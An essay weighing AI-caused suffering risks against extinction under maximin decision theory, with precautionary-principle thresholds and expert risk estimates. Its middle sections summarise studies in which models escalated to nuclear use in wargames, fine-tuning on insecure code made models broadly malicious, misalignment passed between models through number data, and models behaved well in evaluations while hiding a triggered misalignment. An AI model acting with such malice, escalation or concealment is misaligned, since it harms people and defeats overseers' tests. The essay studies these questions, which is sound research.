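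The weakest assumption in the table is probably that the workers' experiences would be bad. As far as anyone knows, a warning signal can change what a program does without hurting. Anthis (2022) suggests in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* that builders may be able to leave the capacity for suffering out of minds that do unpleasant work. Whether they would depends on how useful suffering is. DiGiovanni thinks suffering on this route is unlikely by default if painless minds are easy to design, but some agents will not make the effort if designing them is hard.

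In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor argued that an AI without compassion would create suffering minds if doing so helped its goals even slightly. But such an indifferent AI would also remove suffering that made workers even slightly less productive.

Althaus and Gloor also concede that an indifferent process could create happy minds, but argue that people value only a narrow range of experiences, so an indifferent AI would be more likely to produce something terrible than something we would value highly. Many people might see little value, for instance, in a few seconds of bliss in a mind with no past or future. Anyone who does value such moments should expect an indifferent process to lead to a future with both good and bad in it.

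There is no accepted test for whether a computer system suffers, so the best evidence on this route is forecasts. Caviola and Saad asked whether the total welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative ten years after the first one appears. Of the 52 people who answered, 20 per cent expected it to be negative. The median answer was one step above neutral on a seven-point scale. The optimists said that developers might design digital minds to be happy, and that happy minds might be more productive and easier to sell. The pessimists thought developers would care about usefulness and neglect welfare, and that training itself might hurt.

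The median respondent also expected humans to have created only 37 per cent of digital minds deliberately, and expected only 10 per cent of digital minds to have a social role that involves talking with people. On these estimates, most digital minds would be created by accident and work where people don't see them, so their suffering could go unnoticed, as Daniel worries. But someone who expects total welfare to be negative after ten years may not expect vast suffering, since the total could be only slightly below zero and humans might still be able to put things right.

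### Threats that someone carries out

Suppose an AI called A controls vast resources and cares about sentient beings. Another AI, B, doesn't care about them and wants some of A's resources. B threatens to create and torture a huge number of minds unless A hands over the resources. The table gives invented values for the possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Value for A | Value for B |
|---|---|---|
| A gives in | −10 | 10 |
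| A refuses and B drops the threat | 0 | 0 |
| A refuses and B carries out the threat | −1,000 | −1 |

Once A has refused, B does better by dropping the threat, because torture uses up resources and gains B nothing. A therefore has reason to refuse, unless B has committed in advance to carrying out the threat, perhaps by running a program that it can't later change. If p is the probability that A will give in, the expected value of that commitment for B is 10p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/11. But A may already have committed to never giving in, to discourage threats. If each commits before learning of the other's commitment, B tortures the minds, even though both would have preferred almost any other outcome.

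This chain assumes that neither AI can overpower the other, that B can create victims using few resources, and that the two fail to reach a bargain. It also assumes at least one of them cares about suffering, because otherwise the threat would be pointless. So this route could lead to vast suffering even if most powerful agents opposed cruelty. The result might still be a mixed future, with A's own civilisation flourishing elsewhere.

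Anthis gives two reasons to doubt that such threats would cause much suffering. Threats may work without agents often having to carry them out, and agents may deter them by committing themselves in advance. Such commitments could fail in the way the example illustrates. DiGiovanni agrees that an AI would have an incentive to avoid a conflict that leaves everyone worse off, but notes that human governments have the same incentive and still go to war. The causes researchers have identified for wars between rational opponents would apply to AI systems too.

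In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents respond to threats. The agents ran on large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios. In a typical case, someone threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless it leaves a market. The researchers tried to make the agents respond to a threat to burn $100 exactly as they would to a threat of real harm, so that a refusal would lead only to wasted money. Two of their methods came much closer to this than plain instructions did. Because the agents only received threats, the experiment does not show how often an AI would carry one out.

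In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, where they could make threats and act on them. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do, without seeing its opponent's choice. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. When a model took an action at the nuclear level, its opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time, and no model surrendered or withdrew in any game.

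Some features of the games encouraged escalation. Twelve of the 21 had a deadline, and in some scenarios a model was told that its opportunity might not come again. GPT-5.2 was restrained without a deadline and far more aggressive with one. Accidents can also turn a threat into harm that nobody chose. The simulation imitated them by randomly replacing some choices with more extreme ones, which caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks.

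Models look much more cautious when researchers ask them for a single piece of advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended strikes most often, but in only 1.9 per cent of its answers. The models gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions.

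The two studies suggest that repeated moves under pressure are more dangerous than a model's first inclination, though the models and questions differed too much for a strict comparison. Both studies are very different from the example of A and B, because the models were playing human leaders, had nothing of their own at stake, and never threatened to create minds in order to torture them.

### Cruelty with lasting power

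To cause vast suffering, a cruel ruler would have to gain power, acquire the means to create enormous numbers of victims, and stay in control long enough to use those means. AI could help with each of these. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, and on successors, who sometimes reverse their policies. AI systems could do the work of the soldiers and officials, and keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death.

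Few people want others to suffer for its own sake, but DiGiovanni, drawing on research by Althaus and Baumann, explains why those few may have disproportionate influence. Sadism tends to occur together with psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, so people who enjoy cruelty may also be unusually manipulative and eager for power. The desire to punish is much more common. Many people believe that those who break the most important moral rules deserve to suffer, beyond what is needed to reform them or deter others. Someone with that belief and unlimited power could inflict terrible suffering without considering it cruel.

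An AI might also acquire cruel aims. Daniel thought it very unlikely that anyone would create an AI whose ultimate goal was suffering, and nobody has proposed a good reason for a developer to want one. But such aims might arise by accident. Training could reward an AI for harming its rivals, or an AI could pick up vengeful habits from human writing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes unpublished experiments on whether models become spiteful after training on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss.

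*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that malice can arise by accident. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they gave it a little more training, on 6,000 programming tasks. Each task came with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. In 20 per cent of its answers, it did things like praise Nazi ideology, give dangerous advice or say that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did so on these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50 per cent.

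The effect did not appear when the same flawed code came with a request for it, such as for teaching. The researchers concluded that the model was responding to the apparent intent behind the code. A popular explanation is that models learn "personas" from text, which are sets of traits that tend to occur together, and that an example of one malicious trait brings out the rest.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that existed before any fine-tuning. Blocking it during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced rates of up to 62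 per cent in a similar way. They also found that fine-tuning on documents written by people did not reliably make models malicious, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did.

This kind of malice can spread from one model to another. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* found that training on number sequences generated by a misaligned model could make another model misaligned, even after numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, were removed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the early training data about AI across four models. Better data did not protect them, and all four became misaligned after the same kinds of narrow fine-tuning.

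None of these models had anything close to a dictator's power, and Betley and colleagues describe their malice as diffuse and without a goal. To cause vast suffering, an AI would have to pursue a cruel aim consistently for years and resist correction, but GPT-4o gave an acceptable answer four times out of five. Still, the experiments undermine the reassuring idea that a cruel AI could exist only if someone set out to build it.

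### Almost the right values

Suppose an AI's designers want it to maximise H − S, where H is the total happiness in the world and S is the total suffering, and they do everything right except for one reversed sign. Their AI tries to maximise S − H, so it has reason to create as much suffering and as little happiness as it can. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips gives no weight to happiness or suffering, so it causes suffering only as a by-product, where that helps it make paperclips. The sign error therefore leads more directly to a future in which nearly every life is bad.

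DiGiovanni calls this a "near miss". Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so most failures to give an AI the right values would leave it indifferent to suffering. A near miss can happen only after somebody has made suffering matter to the AI. The AI might also have a mistaken idea of happiness. For example, it might count a mind as happy whenever the mind reports being happy, and create enormous numbers of minds that are in agony but always say they feel wonderful.

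Either mistake could cause vast suffering only if nobody noticed it until the AI was powerful enough to prevent a correction. The first mistake, a reversed sign, has happened before, with trivial consequences. OpenAI researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. An AI with a reversed sign would probably behave so badly in its first tests that its designers would notice. A subtly wrong idea of happiness would be harder to detect, because the AI might behave as its designers hoped in every situation they thought to test.

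Some experiments suggest that tests can miss serious problems. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues trained models that behaved well in general evaluations but became misaligned when a question resembled the harmful part of their training. Asking a model whether it is misaligned may not reveal the problem either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko fine-tuned a model on six kinds of bad material, including risky financial advice and insecure code. Some of the resulting models described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers and still described themselves as aligned AI systems. The researchers in these experiments knew where to look for the problem because they had caused it, but the designers of an AI with a slightly wrong idea of happiness would not know where to look.

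The experiments that produced malicious models are weak evidence for the near-miss route. A small amount of extra training turned a helpful assistant into a hostile one, so teaching an AI good values might be what makes it capable of the opposite. But Betley and colleagues found the same effect in a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained in how to behave. When they put their questions in the form of a programming task, the base model gave misaligned answers more often than the version trained in how to behave, although they caution against relying on the exact rates. Evidently, a model can learn enough about malice from the text it is trained on, without being taught good values.

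## Whether these scenarios are realistic enough to count

The four routes are speculative scenarios, and anyone could invent a worse one. Gardiner's realism condition is meant to keep such inventions out of maximin decisions, but it requires only that outcomes be realistic in some appropriate sense. Whether AI-caused suffering meets the condition depends on what that sense is.

### Why bare possibility is not enough

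The philosopher Neil Manson considered a version of the precautionary principle, which he called the catastrophe principle, that tells people to take precautions against an activity if, for all anyone knows, it could cause a catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, compare this to Pascal's wager, in which the mere possibility of eternal suffering after death is reason enough to become a Christian. The usual objection to Pascal is that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe only to be safe. Manson objects to the catastrophe principle in the same way. For all anyone knows, a precaution could itself lead to catastrophe, so the principle counts against the precaution too.

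Such stories are easy to make up about all three uses of resources. A malaria net might save a child who grows up to help a tyrant build a merciless AI. Preventing a pandemic might preserve the civilisation that builds such an AI. A researcher who studies how AI systems make threats might publish something that helps one of them make better threats. Nothing we know rules any of this out. If a scenario only had to be possible to count, vast suffering would be the worst outcome of all three actions, and also of doing nothing.

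Sunstein makes the related objection that the strongest precautionary principles would forbid both regulating an activity and leaving it alone, because each carries some possible danger. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal.

We can check for such inequalities by asking whether the same action could just as plausibly have the opposite effect, and whether the alternative could just as plausibly cause the same catastrophe. These questions help in appraising arguments about what could possibly happen, which *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* observes are common in debates about new technologies such as nanotechnology. The story about the malaria net fails the first test, because the child could just as plausibly grow up to stop the tyrant. A warning against creating a trillion sentient workers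 with no regard for their welfare does better, because creating them is clearly more likely to cause vast suffering than to prevent it.

Someone who maximises expected value can dismiss the malaria-net story because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Under maximin they don't, because the tyrant's AI is still a possible result of giving the net, and the chance that the child becomes a hero doesn't improve the worst case. A follower of maximin therefore has to exclude far-fetched outcomes before comparing any actions.

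### What makes a threat credible

Some filters require reasons for believing in a threat rather than a numerical probability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as a precedent, an analogy with known cases, or a good fit with other things we know. He distinguishes plausibility from probability, so a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost certainly won't happen. AI-caused suffering would probably pass this test, since slavery and factory farming are precedents for one of the routes to it, but the test may be too easy to pass.

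Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, is more demanding. He gives three conditions that together are enough to require prompt action: the possible losses are massive, prevention would not cost too much, and the losses have reached a "threshold likelihood". A danger reaches this threshold when scientists understand the mechanism that would produce it and can see that the conditions for that mechanism are emerging. Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". He also insists that when we don't know a probability, we have no reason to assume it is small.

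The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet is a threat realistic enough to count. It would eventually raise the sea by about 3.3 metres, and would probably be irreversible after a tipping point. Scientists cannot say exactly where that point is or how fast the ice will melt, but they understand how burning fossil fuels warms the planet and how warming affects ice, and they can observe both. In 1978 the glaciologist J. H. Mercer predicted that the loss of this ice would probably be the first disastrous result of continuing to burn fossil fuels. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change still thought a collapse unlikely this century. In 2014 researchers reported that an irreversible collapse had already begun, though it would probably take two or three hundred years. As Shue points out, the last chance to prevent a disaster can come long before the disaster itself, and in this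 case it passed before most people had noticed.

Evidence other than mechanism and conditions could also count. Independent lines of research may point to the same outcome, experts may agree about it, or something similar may have happened before. It also matters whether the system in question has often surprised the people who study it.

*What's the worst case?* (2010) discusses, in general terms, how anyone can justify a claim about the worst case without reliable probabilities. The philosopher Gregor Betz defines a possibility as something consistent with our relevant background knowledge. Curry (2019) explains that Betz then separates verified possibilities, which someone has shown to be possible, from unverified ones, which someone has described but nobody has shown to be either possible or impossible. Betz thinks we don't have to choose between counting only verified possibilities,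 which would leave out many real dangers, and counting everything that nobody has refuted, which would let in almost any story. He thinks policy-makers should hear about possibilities of every kind, including those merely put forward, with their status made clear.

Labeling a scenario "unverified" is good advice for a scientist writing a report, but a follower of maximin can't use that advice as it stands. Maximin gives every outcome in the comparison the same weight, whether or not it is labeled unverified.

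### A number below which to ignore a risk

Risk regulators often use a de minimis threshold, a probability below which they ignore a risk. The name comes from a legal maxim that courts should not concern themselves with trifles. The US Food and Drug Administration introduced the idea in the 1980s. Many substances can cause cancer in principle, but the agency argued that it should ignore those that are very unlikely to do so in the amounts people actually use. In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, Carter and Peterson (2014) mention food additives that carry a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 19 billion, and say it would be absurd to take precautions against them.

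We can't simply apply this figure to AI. If all eight billion people alive ate the additives, we would expect less than one case of cancer. But with a 1-in-19-billion chance of 10²⁵ suffering beings, the number in Althaus and Gloor's mixed future, the expected number of suffering beings is about 500 trillion. One reason to ignore the additives is that the expected harm is so small, and that reason doesn't apply to vast suffering.

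It may be reasonable to ask for less evidence when the possible harm is greater. Carter and Peterson see a difficulty in this, because people with different interests disagree about how bad a harm would be. For example, an environmental agency may regard the extinction of an Alaskan salmon species as a disaster, while a company that wants to build there may not. If the standard of evidence depends on severity, someone must decide whose judgement to use, but a single standard for every harm would give irreversible catastrophes no special treatment. The difficulty is less serious for a uniformly miserable future than for a mixed one, since people disagree far more about how bad a mixed future would be.

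A defender of precaution can also apply the standard in two stages. A threat must first reach a minimum level of credibility, which is the same however terrible the threat is. Once threats reach that minimum, worse ones need less further evidence to justify precautions. The fear that 5G telephone networks will damage people's health fails the first stage because it has no credible scientific basis, and it would still fail if the imagined damage were worse. On this approach, vast suffering can't be included in the comparison just because it would be vast.

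#### When the estimate itself is unreliable

A threshold also has to take account of how far we can trust an estimate. Carter and Peterson imagine someone who estimates a one-in-a-billion probability that a substance will cause cancer, but who gives only a 1 per cent probability that this estimate is correct. It would be ridiculous to ignore the risk on that basis, because the true figure could be much higher. Yet the obvious way to combine the two numbers is to multiply them:

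0.01 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹¹

The result is one in a hundred billion, so the less we trust the estimate, the safer the substance appears.

Carter and Peterson consider instead calculating the probability that the substance is safe. Multiplying that probability by 0.01 makes safety look less likely, as it should, but they find no principled reason to calculate it this way round. We could also keep the estimate and our confidence in it separate. Suppose we ignore a risk only if our estimate is below one in a billion and we are at least 90 per cent sure of it. We would then ignore a risk just under one in a billion if we were 90 per cent sure, but not a risk of one in a trillion if we were 89.9 per cent sure. This seems wrong too, since the second risk is so much smaller.

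Some of the trouble comes from an incomplete calculation. If there is a 99 per cent chance that the estimate is wrong, the probability of harm in that case has to be included as well. Suppose it is one in a thousand:

(0.01 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00099

The total is nearly a million times the original estimate, as common sense would suggest. Multiplying 0.01 by 10⁻⁹ and stopping there assumes there is no danger if the estimate is wrong. But under deep uncertainty, we may have no idea what figure to use in place of 0.001.

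One reply to Carter and Peterson accepts the multiplication only for a fixed outcome, the worst realistic one. Suppose climate models suggest that the North Sea will rise by at most one metre this century. Doubts about the models are a reason to worry about a larger rise, so more doubt calls for more caution. But suppose scientists conclude, after accounting for all their doubts, that two metres is the realistic worst case. We are then no longer asking whether the rise could be larger. If the evidence for a two-metre rise turns out to be weaker than they thought, that outcome becomes less credible, and multiplying gives the right result.

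The reply works for the North Sea, but it doesn't really explain the cancer example, in which the outcome was the same all along. The difference is whether the doubtful evidence was reassuring or alarming. Doubting the reassuring one-in-a-billion estimate makes the danger look greater, while doubting the alarming evidence for a two-metre rise makes it look smaller. The case for AI-caused suffering consists mostly of arguments that something terrible could happen, so doubting them gives us less reason to fear it. If the scenarios are speculative, that is therefore a good reason to exclude them. Still, doubts about the four known routes don't show that there are no others.

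### Many steps in each route

Each route depends on several uncertain steps, and each added step makes the route less likely. The table illustrates this for suffering as a by-product, using invented figures. Each figure is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that give no weight to welfare gain control of vast resources | 0.5 | 50% |
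| They create huge numbers of minds that are sentient | 0.3 | 15% |
| Those minds have mostly bad experiences | 0.3 | 4.5% |
| The suffering grows or lasts until it far exceeds all suffering on Earth so far | 0.1 | 0.45% |

No single step is extremely unlikely, but the whole route has less than a 1 in 200 chance of happening. Estimating the chance of the whole route is useful because a detailed story can seem more believable than a vague one, even though every added detail is another thing that might not happen.

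However, the result is very sensitive to the inputs. If we halve all four probabilities, the total falls to about 0.03 per cent. If we raise them to 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, it rises to 3.5 per cent. A sensible person could hold either set, yet the second total is more than a hundred times the first. A sceptic can also make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and forgetting that success at one step may make success at the next more likely. For example, an AI that already controls vast resources has a better chance of keeping the suffering going.

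### Several routes to the same outcome

In the 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor argued that even if each scenario of vast suffering is improbable, the probability that at least one will occur may be fairly high. They cited research by Bar-Hillel and Neter, who found in 1993 that people sometimes rate the chance that at least one of several events will happen as lower than the chance of a particular one of them, although it cannot be lower.

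If three independent routes each have a probability of 0.45 per cent, the chance that none happens is 0.9955³, or about 98.7 per cent, so the chance that at least one happens is about 1.3 per cent.

The routes are not independent, because most of them need digital minds that can suffer. This dependence has little effect on the total probability. If all three routes share a first step with a probability of 0.5, the total is still about 1.3 per cent. If they share their first three steps, it is about 1.2 per cent. The dependence would matter more if someone proved that computers cannot be sentient, because almost all the scenarios would then fail together, leaving mainly those that involve people or animals.

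This argument does little for scenarios that are each very unlikely. Three equally likely routes are together at most three times as likely as one. If each had one chance in a million, about ten thousand would be needed to reach 1 per cent. Althaus and Gloor could answer that the list is incomplete, and that we should allow for causes nobody has thought of. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, likewise warns against neglecting relevant possibilities and underestimating how uncertain the future is. But unknown causes might produce vast happiness too, and they can't satisfy a test like Shue's, which requires a mechanism that scientists understand.

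Althaus and Gloor also argue from history. Natural selection operates without regard to welfare, and it produced enormous suffering among wild animals. An AI that operates the same way might do so too. This precedent supports the claim that such a process can create suffering minds, but it is weaker evidence that an AI would, because natural selection could not produce painless substitutes for pain and an advanced AI perhaps could.

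### How likely researchers think vast suffering is

Numerical estimates are scarce, even from people who work on the problem. The survey by Caviola and Saad gives no probability of vast suffering. In the 2023 guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni writes that the worst suffering risks seem much less likely than human extinction, but he gives no figure for either. He mentions two general reasons to think these risks very improbable, which are that there is no direct evidence for them and that most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. But technology could make space settlement possible and give powerful agents far greater means of causing suffering, and some of these agents may find suffering useful even if they don't want it.

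DiGiovanni also acknowledges that nobody has made a case for thinking suffering risks highly probable. He claims only that they may not be so improbable that we should disregard them. For maximin, vast suffering only has to be probable enough to count. If it is, it doesn't matter if extinction is ten or a hundred times as likely.

Althaus and Gloor report that some notable effective altruists, in conversation with them, expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering, on average over all the ways it might go. To turn this ratio into a probability, suppose the future will contain either a certain large amount of happiness or an equally large amount of suffering. A ratio of a million to one then means that the bad future has about one chance in a million, and a ratio of a hundred to one means that its probability is about 1 per cent. If the bad future contained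 less suffering than the good one contained happiness, it could be more likely for the same ratio.

Althaus and Gloor thought a ratio of a million to one was far too optimistic. They argued that it would require an enormous amount of evidence, and that anyone who takes seriously the chance that their model of the future is wrong should choose a less extreme ratio. They agreed that the ratio is above one, and plausibly well above it, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But they added that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain a vast amount of it, so a typical future is less likely to be good than the average suggests.

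### Some scenarios are more credible than others

"Vast suffering" covers a range of outcomes, and some may meet Shue's requirement while others don't. The table gives rough judgements of whether several of them meet each of its two parts.

| Outcome | Do we understand the mechanism? | Are the conditions coming together? |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet | Yes | Yes, measurably |
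| Suffering among huge numbers of AI workers | Partly: the economic motive is familiar, but nobody knows whether programs can suffer | Largely: computing power and the use of AI agents are growing |
| Suffering of wild animals that settlers take to other planets | Mostly: wild animals already suffer | Hardly: nobody has settled another planet |
| Torture of minds to carry out a threat between AI systems | Partly: wars show how bargaining can fail | Hardly: no AI controls vast resources of its own |
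| Torment throughout the galaxy by a cruel AI | Partly: training can produce malice, but not so far a lasting cruel goal | Hardly |
| Infinite torment | No | No |

The scenario of suffering AI workers comes closest to the ice sheet, since companies have every reason to run as many useful AI systems as they can afford. The large gap is whether those systems could be sentient. Nobody has shown that software can or can't suffer, so in Betz's terms suffering software is an unverified possibility. A strict reading of Shue would exclude the scenario, since we can hardly claim to understand a mechanism if we don't know whether its most important part can exist.

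A more lenient reading is also reasonable, because expert opinion can help make a threat credible, and most of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed think digital minds are possible. Their agreement deserves some weight, but it rests mainly on philosophical argument, so it deserves less than physicists' agreement about melting ice, which rests on measurements.

Few people doubt that wild animals can suffer, but the scenario involving them requires space settlement on a huge scale. Galaxy-wide torment is even less credible, because it requires both space settlement and an AI that keeps a cruel aim and can't be stopped.

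The most credible version of the AI worker scenario, in which the workers suffer on Earth for some decades, may not involve enough suffering to count as vast. Suppose, for illustration, that an average of a trillion animals have been suffering at any moment over the past 500 million years. A trillion AI workers suffering equally badly would need another 500 million years to match that total, and a million trillion would need 500 years. Whether the workers would become that numerous or last that long is the least certain part of the scenario.

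However, maximin requires only a realistic outcome worse than extinction, not one on that scale. If a trillion AI workers have lives worth −1 each and ten billion people have lives worth +10 each, the total is −900 billion. Anyone who adds up welfare and gives suffering at least as much weight as happiness will think extinction would have been better, even though the suffering is far less than the definition of a suffering risk requires. The third premise is easier to defend if it covers outcomes like this one as well as vast suffering in the strict sense.

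### Where to put the threshold

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the probability of extinction is 5 per cent, that of suffering AI workers is 1 per cent, that of galaxy-wide torment is 0.01 per cent and that of infinite torment is one in a trillion. Suppose also that each of these outcomes is worse than the one before it. The worst outcome a follower of maximin has to consider then depends entirely on the threshold:

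| Ignore outcomes less likely than | Worst outcome that remains |
|---|---|
| 2% | Extinction |
| 0.1% | Suffering AI workers |
| 0.001% | Galaxy-wide torment |
| No threshold | Infinite torment |

If the threshold for counting a scenario as realistic is high, extinction is the worst outcome that counts, and the argument for prioritising suffering risks fails. With a very low threshold, or none, galaxy-wide torment is not the worst outcome either, because infinite torment is worse. Althaus and Gloor mention in a footnote that a powerful AI might create new universes, or enlarge this one in a way that increases suffering in "Boltzmann brains", minds that form from random fluctuations of matter. They consider it unlikely that physics allows this. Someone who sets the threshold low enough to include these possibilities would have to worry about them more than about anything that might happen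 to AI workers.

Someone who already cares about suffering risks might be tempted to set the threshold for realism so that it admits the scenario they worry about and nothing worse. To avoid this, they need a reason for the threshold that doesn't depend on which scenarios it admits. One option is to require a mechanism, meaning some understanding of how the scenario could happen. Infinite torment fails this test because nobody has any idea how a finite machine could torment anyone forever in a universe like ours, whatever probability we assign to it. The scenario of suffering AI workers at least partly passes. The test can therefore exclude the strangest horrors without excluding every outcome worse than extinction, but where the line falls depends on how much understanding we judge to be enough.

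Turner and Hartzell point out that if the slightest indication of harm is enough, every risky activity counts as a threat, but if we demand a great deal of evidence, the precautionary principle will not apply to the uncertain cases it is meant for. If the evidence that AI workers can suffer had to be as solid as the evidence about the ice sheet, the same standard would rule out nearly all early warnings about technologies that don't yet exist.

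Too lenient a threshold also has a practical drawback. Hansson argues in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that unrealistic scenarios can do harm in applied ethics by drawing attention away from more urgent issues. If a donor would otherwise give to people in poverty, that harm could be considerable. This is a reason to be careful about which scenarios we call realistic, but it doesn't establish which ones are.

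#### Dividing up the outcomes

Another defect of a numerical threshold is that its result can depend on how we describe the outcomes, which directly affects the argument from several routes. Suppose we ignore outcomes with a probability below 1 per cent. If we list the three routes to vast suffering separately, each has a probability of 0.45 per cent and we ignore them all. If we list "vast suffering" as a single outcome, its probability is 1.3 per cent and it decides the choice. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses this kind of problem as "partition sensitivity".

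It is sensible to judge tiny, repeated risks by the risk of the whole policy, as with seat belts. Going without a belt for one mile may raise your chance of death by less than one in a billion. If you ignored every risk that small, you could ignore this one on every mile you drove and never wear a belt. Yet the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, which is worth worrying about.

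The equivalent for outcomes is to ask how likely things are to turn out at least as badly as a given level. If t is the threshold, an action's security level becomes the lowest value v for which the probability of an outcome worth v or less is at least t. How we divide up the routes then makes no difference, because every route to v or below counts towards the same total, including routes nobody has thought of, as far as we can judge their probability. Applying this version of the rule requires some idea of whether the total is above or below t, but a rough range may be enough unless t falls inside it.

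Even this version has a sharp cutoff. If t is 1 per cent, a disaster with a probability of 1.01 per cent can determine what we should do, while one that is a million times worse but has a probability of 0.99 per cent has no influence. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that some such awkwardness is hard to avoid, because every theory about the value of uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good, however great, for a tiny chance of something sufficiently better. A timid theory permits turning down any possible gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

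The alternatives to a threshold also have serious problems, so its sharp cutoff alone is not a decisive reason to reject it. But the cutoff lets a small disagreement about evidence completely change what maximin recommends. Someone who accepts expert opinion about digital minds as good enough evidence can count suffering AI workers as a realistic outcome, and so has at least one that is worse than extinction. If they instead require a mechanism as well understood as melting ice, they will exclude that outcome, and extinction may still be the worst realistic one.

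## The other three conditions for using maximin

Even if suffering AI workers, or something equally bad, count as a realistic outcome, maximin suits the choice between reducing suffering risks, preventing extinction and giving aid only if Rawls's three conditions also hold. The probabilities must be unknown or very unreliable, gains above the guaranteed minimum must matter little, and the rejected actions must have outcomes one can hardly accept. Rawls designed the veil of ignorance so that all three would hold, but they may not hold for a donor, so each needs checking.

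### Unreliable probabilities

Sunstein distinguishes two degrees of Knightian uncertainty. Under pure uncertainty, people know nothing about how likely the outcomes are. Under bounded uncertainty, they know that a probability lies in some range, say between 10 and 20 per cent, but not where in the range. The wider the range, the less they know. With a range of 1.99 to 2 per cent they practically know the odds, but with a range of 1 to 99 per cent they know almost nothing.

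One of Sunstein's examples is the probability that AI will cause horrific harm in the next 50 years. We can't use past frequencies to determine whether it is 10, 20 or 60 per cent, because nothing comparable has happened before. Sunstein doubts that people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief have a better basis for choosing a number.

Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event, since we can infer such numbers from their choices. Sunstein replies that we could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean the dogs never face real uncertainty. He also borrows the social theorist Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who, if pressed, could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in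 the year 3000, though it would be odd to act on the answer.

Sunstein gives more weight to the objection that pure uncertainty is rare. Officials can usually defend at least a range, such as a 1 to 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, which weakens the case for maximin. He concedes that most regulatory problems are like this, but thinks that unusual cases of pure uncertainty do arise and that we face some now.

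#### How far the experts disagree

There are many estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction or loss of control. In a 2023 survey reported in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, people attending a summit on existential risk in February 2026 gave a median of 25 per cent on a similar question limited to the years before 2100. A comment below that survey gives figures from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from specialists and from "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records.

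| Who gave the estimates | Outcome | Spread of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar loss of power | Middle 90 per cent of answers: 0% to 70% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100 | All answers: 5% to 95% |
| Specialists and superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI before 2100 | Middle 90 per cent of answers: less than one in a million to 37%, leaving out seven people who answered zero |

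Well-known individuals disagree just as much. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, says 10 to 20 per cent, but adds that anyone giving such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Some researchers warn of the danger without giving a number. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" that people will irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term.

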